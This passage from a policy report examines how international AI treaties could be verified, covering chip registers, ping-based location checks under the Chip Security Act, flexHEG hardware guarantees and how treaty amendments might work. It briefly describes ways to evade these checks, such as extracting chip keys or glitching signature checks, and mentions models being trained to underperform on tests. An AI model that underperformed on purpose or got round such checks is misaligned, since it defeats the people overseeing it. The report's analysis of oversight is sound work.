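Inspectors could also re-run a sample of a company's declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and check that the results match. This would show that the declared code and data produced the declared output, but it would not rule out undeclared work. AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a job, which makes exact matching difficult and could let a company hide some information in its outputs.

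The re-running software would be easy to replace, because it would sit in the inspectors' own facility, and it could also adapt to new treaty terms. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying most rules involves much the same task: establishing what models, data and code a company used so that inspectors can run tests on them. If a company had kept complete records, inspectors could test them against a rule written after the work was done. But they could not recover anything the company had never been required to store.

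The trusted data center would be harder to arrange than the software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues note that the data center's location could affect whether states accept an agreement, since each would worry about who would control the facility if the agreement collapsed.

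A chip register, which lists each chip with its owner and location, is the easiest layer to revise. Inspectors can use it to see how much computing power each party has and where to look, but not what the chips are doing. Officials can add a field to the database in an afternoon, although they may struggle to fill it in for chips sold years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The researchers had identified the buildings for about 15 percent, but had searched only large sites.

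New chips are easier to register because a few companies dominate their production, while old ones are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably spot facilities using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller facilities.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification may be the first of these functions that a government makes compulsory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

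Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the leading method of locating chips works. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal and reply can have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers in total, because nothing goes faster than light. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China, about 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because ordinary network delays make it look farther away than it is.

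CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that these timed signals, or pings, are the best option if physical inspections back them up. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar. The main weakness is again the private key, because a smuggler who extracted it could use a device in Malaysia to answer pings meant for a chip in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* instead proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. This method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

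Pings do not necessarily require a new chip. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100, which was on sale long before Congress became interested in chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking rules "potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026). In December 2025 Nvidia had announced software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

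The Chip Security Act was still not law in mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a version in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would try to attach the act to the annual defense bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its defense bill by October, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted. On November 18, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that negotiations were continuing and that the final text should appear in December.

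The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. That is fairly flexible, and Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the department would also have to study additional methods. But the text Rehman quotes limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". CSET recommends letting companies try different methods during a test period before regulators mandate any.

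A later AI treaty might inherit this function, because it would already be working on millions of chips. It would be a poor fit in several ways:

- The act covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not reach chips that stay in the United States, or those that Chinese companies make for use at home.
- A ping can show that a chip is probably in the right country, but a treaty would need to know which data center it is in and what it is doing.
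- CSET wants a third party certified by the Commerce Department to run the servers, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept as neutral.

China is already suspicious of the idea. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The bill's supporters try to answer such fears. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the act forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them.

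### How fast a new mechanism spreads

Suppose every new AI chip carries a verification mechanism from today, no old chips retire, and the number of installed chips grows by a factor of g each year. After t years there are gᵗ times as many chips as at the start. The original chips, which lack the mechanism, are 1/gᵗ of the total, so the share that has it is 1 − 1/gᵗ.

| Years after the start | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
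|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% | 99.6% |

The right value of g is uncertain. The UN board says that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is fourfold a year. The number of installed chips has probably grown more slowly, because newer chips are faster and companies have used more chips in each training run. If g measures computing power instead of the number of chips, the formula gives the share of computing power covered, which would rise faster.

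Even when most chips have the mechanism, those without it can support many large training runs. With 20.2 million chips at the start and g = 2, there would be 80.8 million after two years, and 75 percent would have the mechanism. The other 20.2 million would lack it and, at 29,000 chips per run, could carry out about 700 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Old chips eventually wear out or become too expensive to run, but a government planning to cheat would have a reason to keep them.

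If only half of new chips carry the mechanism, as might happen under a law that covers only exports, coverage is 37.5 percent after two years at g = 2 and never rises above 50 percent.

The same arithmetic shows how long a mistake in the circuits would last. Suppose engineers discover a flaw two years after the mechanism is introduced and correct it in all new chips. At g = 2, 75 percent of installed chips have the flaw on the day of the correction. That share falls to 19 percent after two years and 5 percent after four. At g = 3, it starts at 89 percent and falls to 10 percent after two years. Faster growth shrinks the flawed share sooner but leaves more flawed chips in use, about 162 million compared with 61 million.

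Engineers can add attached devices without waiting for new chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy these devices in perhaps several months of focused effort, and could also fit them to old chips. If an attached device such as a tap had a flaw, the parties could replace every tap without replacing any chips.

### What existed in late 2026

The working equipment is still small-scale. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the verification methods. Because that team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures,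 the site is more informative than a demonstration by the equipment's designers.

Amodo distinguishes general-purpose tools, which can check several rules, from tools tied to a single claim. It cannot build everything at once, so it asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Network taps combined with re-running are fairly general. A limit on how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside is narrower. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but an external connection that is too slow for training across many groups, though still fast enough to send answers to users.

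That limit would be cheap and need no access to a company's code, so it suits a treaty against large training runs. It would help little if the parties later decided to restrict AI research, since a small experiment can fit inside one group of chips. Governments in a hurry might well choose this limit because it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

Harack and colleagues compare what states could verify now with what they could verify after a serious effort.

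| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
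| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could verify today concern sharing, where the parties want to show each other what they are doing. Verifying restrictions on computation requires equipment that is only now reaching the pilot stage. The five-year column also assumes political will.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose starting with information from outside the chips. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They suggest a Global AI Monitoring Network that would use power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud AI services, and voluntary reports from equipment. Inspectors would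 visit sites when the data looked odd, without waiting for one government to accuse another.

The proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues needs no new chips, but none of its four sources of information could show whether a company was spending its compute on research or on customers. If a treaty listed these sources, as the test ban treaty lists its four monitoring technologies, adding network taps later might require an amendment. The researchers also warn that AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection protocols would need continuous revision.

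### What is already fixed

Almost nothing here meets the three conditions for lock-in, because no treaty exists and no government has yet given up a term it wanted. However, the installed chips limit what states could agree on soon. Under a treaty signed next year, states would have to monitor 20 million or more chips with attached devices and inspectors, because many of the chips lack security features that a rival government would trust. Chips with such features were never on sale, so this limit comes from the available technology rather than a bad choice.

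Lock-in is easiest to foresee with location checks. If the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses pings, the United States will have a working system that it controls, and may be reluctant to pay for a second one that China would accept. The software would be easy to change, but control of the keys and servers would be harder to share. Even if sharing control were technically possible, American officials would have security reasons to refuse.

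The more serious risk comes from mechanisms that companies have not yet built into chip circuits. A chip designed only to report large training runs would keep reporting them for as long as it was in use, even if the treaty ended up limiting something else. Chip designers can still avoid this because the main proposals for new on-chip mechanisms remain at the research stage.

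## Can modular or upgradeable design keep treaty terms open, and at what cost?

Chip designers who do not know what a treaty will limit can try to build equipment that would serve several possible limits. They can do this with modular design, which means building a system from parts with agreed interfaces so that engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. Four parts of a verification system are worth keeping separate.

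| Part | Example | A change that should leave the other parts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A device that counts the operations each chip performs | Engineers install a model that resists tampering better |
| Claim | "Training this model took fewer than X operations" | The parties ask for a total across several models |
| Numerical limit | X = 10²⁶ | The parties lower X to 10²⁵ |
| Legal consequence | An inspection if a developer exceeds X | The parties forbid runs above X |

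The American test-ban proposal of 1960 stated its limit as a seismic magnitude, which tied the limit to one way of measuring explosions. If it had set the limit in kilotons and left the conversion formula to a technical annex, seismologists could have corrected the formula later without reopening the limit. For radioactive gases, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoided this problem by leaving the choice of detector to its operational manuals.

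Keeping the parts separate helps only if the sensor records enough to support the next claim. A count of operations, for example, cannot support a claim about a model's test score. Baker and colleagues add that checking compliance with a technical rule is separate from working out whether the rule achieves its policy goal. The parties could count operations perfectly and still be limiting the wrong thing, so they may need to change the claim as well as the number.

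### How flexHEG would work

The most detailed modular proposal for AI is flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency, from an idea by their co-author David Dalrymple.

A flexHEG device has two main components. One is a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and its memory. If the enclosure detects tampering, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The other is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer inside the enclosure, between the chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, and some of what the chip holds in memory. It encrypts and signs outgoing data so that other devices can verify where the data came from.

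To verify a training run, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to every result it passes on. Other devices combine these receipts as the work proceeds. At the end, they can reduce the record to a single statement, such as "the training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations", so inspectors learn nothing else about the model.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why each receipt has to list every chip's count separately. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the devices kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. A full list avoids this double counting and would take only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

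The rules are software. Governments that approve a new rule each sign the update with a secret key. The guarantee processor compares the signatures with a stored list of approvers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update only if it finds enough valid ones, say five out of seven. The required number of signatures can depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole program and a smaller majority for changing a number within a set range. An update can also change who approves later updates.

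The parties could use the same device for verification alone or for enforcement. If they use it only for verification, it issues receipts but does not restrict the chip's work. The owner can decline an update, because each receipt shows which version of the rules it refers to. The enclosure needs only to reveal tampering afterwards.

The guarantee processor enforces limits by blocking forbidden work. For example, it could halt any run at 10²⁶ operations and hold outside data for three months before a new run can use it. A developer trying to reach 10²⁷ by repeatedly restarting from a saved copy would then need about two and a half years.

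Enforcing a rule also requires forcing updates, since owners could otherwise keep whichever version they liked. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each version expire after about three months and that the chip then lock until its owner installs a new one. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones.

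Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. In their simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states. If one state cheats, both start racing, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability c. Otherwise the cheater wins with probability p, and winning is worth W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so the expected value of cheating is W × (1 − c) × p. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement only if p is above 74 percent.

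Under verification alone, the other state can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps p fairly low. Under enforcement, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips could get far ahead before its rival unlocked its chips. The result is sensitive to the value of winning, W, though. If W is 2, cheating is worthwhile once p is above 56 percent.

### What flexHEG fixes in advance

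The device needs an initial list of approvers, and Aarne and Petrie expect manufacturers to install those approvers' keys during assembly. The guarantee processor's speed and memory limit which rules it can check later.

The position of the verification hardware also affects what it can check. Petrie and Aarne favor building it into the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data center. There it could check network traffic directly, but to check work inside the chip, it would have to read samples of memory and repeat some of the calculations. Researchers do not yet know how easily an owner could falsify those readings.

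FlexHEG could support more of the limits proposed in 2026 than a system built only to detect large training runs. Its devices could in principle check limits on perplexity or general ability by running a secret test on a model and reporting only whether its score was below the limit. However, Petrie and colleagues warn that it is still very difficult to stop developers from training models to do badly on tests.

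A cap on AI research would still be harder to verify, because it depends on the purpose of each job. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

FlexHEG also requires a hardware decision years before it is useful. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the older chips would remain useful for frontier AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips might be ready in 1 to 3 years.

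They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because developers may still be using this decade's data centers well into the next. Deployment by then now looks unlikely. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that the technology was immature and that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it.

The first devices may also be a poor basis for a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect them to develop from commercial security features and American export controls, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that other states would accept such improvised designs for long. As with location checks, governments might be reluctant to replace equipment already in use, even if they could upgrade its software.

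### The costs of keeping options open

A device that only counts operations can run a program short enough for experts to check line by line, but one that can check many different rules also needs an update system and a language for describing AI work precisely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the language and its checks would take about 20 person-years to develop, and the guarantee processor another 10 to 40. The extra code also leaves more room for mistakes. On some chips, an attacker who disturbs the voltage at exactly the right moment can make the chip accept unsigned firmware despite its signature check.

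Chip owners also have to worry about what rules the approvers might load later. The first rule might only count operations, while a later one might report the chip's location or switch it off. Dalrymple originally wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that no update could force chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for software to detect one, and put that software in a layer of firmware that nobody could update.

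Aarne and Petrie also consider guaranteeing owners a basic level of computing that no update could take away. This would reassure owners about future updates, but it would make part of the system rigid again. If that part contained a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

The approval process has its own risks. Aarne and Petrie discuss several arrangements, and each leaves somebody exposed.

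| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign a new rule | One state imposing rules on another | A state that has found a way around the rules vetoes the repair |
| Seven of ten votes approve a new rule | A veto by one state with few votes | The others outvote a state with three votes and slow the chips it mainly uses |
| Any one approver can extend the old rules | Chips locking because talks have failed | A state agrees to stricter rules but secretly extends the old ones in some of its data centers |
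| Two of three approvers must sign an extension | One state secretly extending the old rules | Two states refuse to sign unless the third makes concessions |

Governments may not understand the updates they approve. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both the United States and China still lack institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. If each version of the rules lasts three months, a government without such an institution would regularly have to either sign updates it could not assess or block them. Smaller states would be in an even weaker position.

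### Would openness, joint approval and narrow claims help?

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), who support flexHEG, address these concerns in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* by proposing to make the design fully open so that every party can check it, and to require several parties to approve each update. A reader asked in the comments whether Xi would accept this solution.

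Publishing the design would help reveal deliberate flaws, but some could still go unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. A weakness in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot. They suggest that experts from rival states work on the design together and justify each choice, which would make a deliberate flaw harder to slip in.

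Inspectors would also need to know that the factory had followed the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices and the examination always revealed sabotage, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. They would almost certainly find one if somebody had sabotaged the 29,000 or so needed for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. But one sabotaged device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the sample would have only a one in a thousand chance of including it.

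Rivals that still distrust each other could each build a guarantee processor and put both in every device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, which is affordable if governments consider the agreement vital. The arrangement would work better for two blocs than for ten, and engineers would presumably have to write and test every update twice.

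Joint approval prevents one government from imposing a rule, but it also lets one government block a rule, as the table shows. Joint approval matters most when devices can enforce rules. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that also serves as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties approve each enforcement action.

Narrow claims limit what a state reveals. One example, from Amodo, is the claim that a group of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse caution that such proofs still take so much computation that they suit only a few narrow uses in AI. And if the approvers can force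 an update, agreeing to a narrow claim now does not protect a state from a broader one later.

The replies are most convincing for devices that only verify and whose owners can refuse updates. A state that dislikes a new rule could keep the old version, and the other parties would see this from its receipts. Petrie and colleagues also think this design is probably the best way to protect owners from abusive rules. But the devices would not stop anyone from breaking the agreement, so the parties would have to rely on detecting violations quickly and responding to them.

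### Dedicated, modular or late

Some researchers would rather commit to one design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that tight timelines call for strategic bets and warns against keeping all options open. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when such a bet makes sense.

Suppose a verification system is worth 300 if it fits the treaty's terms and is ready at signing. A dedicated system, built for one expected limit, costs 60 and has a one-in-three chance of fitting. A modular system costs 100 and has a two-in-three chance. If the parties wait until they settle the terms, they can build a dedicated system that is certain to fit, but the delay halves its value.

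| Choice | Expected value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated system now | 300 × 1/3 = 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Modular system now | 300 × 2/3 = 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait for the terms | 300 × 1/2 = 150 | 60 | 90 |

The dedicated system beats the modular one if its chance of fitting, p, is above about 53 percent (300p − 60 > 100). Odds that high are hard to justify for a single limit when limits on research compute, perplexity and ability are also under discussion. The modular system is only slightly better than waiting, and it loses that advantage if it costs more than 110 or if its chance of fitting is below about 63 percent.

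These figures assume that a system that does not fit is worthless and that nobody replaces it. If the parties could scrap it and build the right one late, they would gain 90 from the second system. The dedicated option would then be worth 100 (the original 40, plus a two-in-three chance of 90) and the modular one 130, so both early options would beat waiting. On these numbers, lock-in lowers the value of the dedicated option by 60 and the modular one by 30.

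Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that falls between the dedicated and modular options. Engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers and build a separate, mutually verified data center to run confidential checks. This would put most of the flexibility in one facility that both sides could inspect, instead of in millions of chips.

### Preparing without installing anything

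Waiting is unattractive in this example because it loses half the value, but governments could reduce that loss by doing the research in advance. If spending 20 on prototypes and tests cut the loss from half to a quarter, they would net 225 − 60 − 20 = 145, more than from either early system, even with the chance to replace it. Waiting with this preparation would still beat the 130 from a replaceable modular system as long as delay reduced the value by less than 30 percent.

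IFP made a similar proposal after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP warns that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. It recommends an AI Verification Consortium, run jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The consortium would decide which claims are worth verifying, pay technical teams, and eventually coordinate construction of a pilot data center in which all the work can be verified.

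It would also set up shared test sites, because the equipment is too expensive for most research teams. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster perhaps tens of millions.

For treaty design, the most useful part of the proposal is a competition. Teams from AI companies or national AI institutes would each get a small cluster, run real AI work on it, and sign mock agreements with each other. Organizers would base the agreements on the kinds of deals that companies and governments think they may need. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

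The organizers could also use the competition to measure flexibility. They could start with a cap on training runs, switch to a limit on research compute, and record how long each team took to adapt and what it had to replace. Designers could then use the results to estimate the modular system's chance of fitting the final terms, instead of guessing. However, tests on small clusters would not cover every way a state could cheat, which is partly why IFP wants intelligence agencies to try to defeat the pilot data center.

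China might not regard the consortium's designs as neutral. The same IFP report recommends extending America's lead in AI, tightening controls on chip exports, and collecting more intelligence on Chinese AI companies. IFP does suggest that the two governments discuss which verification technologies they would use, and whether they or a third party would do the audits.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to trust the research behind them. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

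The wording of a claim can greatly change the equipment needed to verify it. To show that training one model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a company needs records of the work that produced that model. To show that it has trained no model above that threshold, it has to account for all the work its chips could have done. Officials who compared such claims early could rule out some equipment before anyone manufactured it.

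Official talks have not reached this level of detail. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could let officials practice exchanging technical information without committing them to any monitoring hardware.

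### Review dates and two speeds of amendment

Upgradeable equipment helps little if the treaty forbids the upgrade. Negotiators could allow changes at two speeds, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for software. A technical committee could change a number within an agreed range by majority vote, but every party would have to consent to a change in the range or the type of claim. The test-ban treaty's faster procedure for changes cannot be used until the treaty enters into force, but signatories to an AI treaty could agree to apply theirs provisionally from signature.

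The width of the range determines how long the faster procedure stays useful. Suppose a committee can set a compute cap anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and starts at 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments, and the committee lowers the cap at the same rate, the cap will reach the bottom of the range in about 3.6 years. IFP thinks the true rate may be at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the range would last a year at most.

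Negotiators would also have to decide whether the committee could both raise and lower the number. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive, which would protect chip owners from abusive updates. Negotiators of nuclear safeguards in the 1970s had the opposite worry, that a majority would use flexibility to weaken inspections. A range with fixed ends limits how far a majority can move the number in either direction.

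The parties also need to decide what happens if a rule reaches its review date and they cannot agree on a replacement, as with thermal cameras under the Open Skies Treaty. If an enforced flexHEG rule expired without a replacement, AI chips would stop working. Keeping the old rule is safer, but it favors any party that benefits from that rule.

The treaty's voting rule should also match the devices' rule for accepting updates. If two-thirds of the parties can legally lower a cap but the chips accept only updates that every party has signed, a government that loses the vote can still block the change by withholding its signature.
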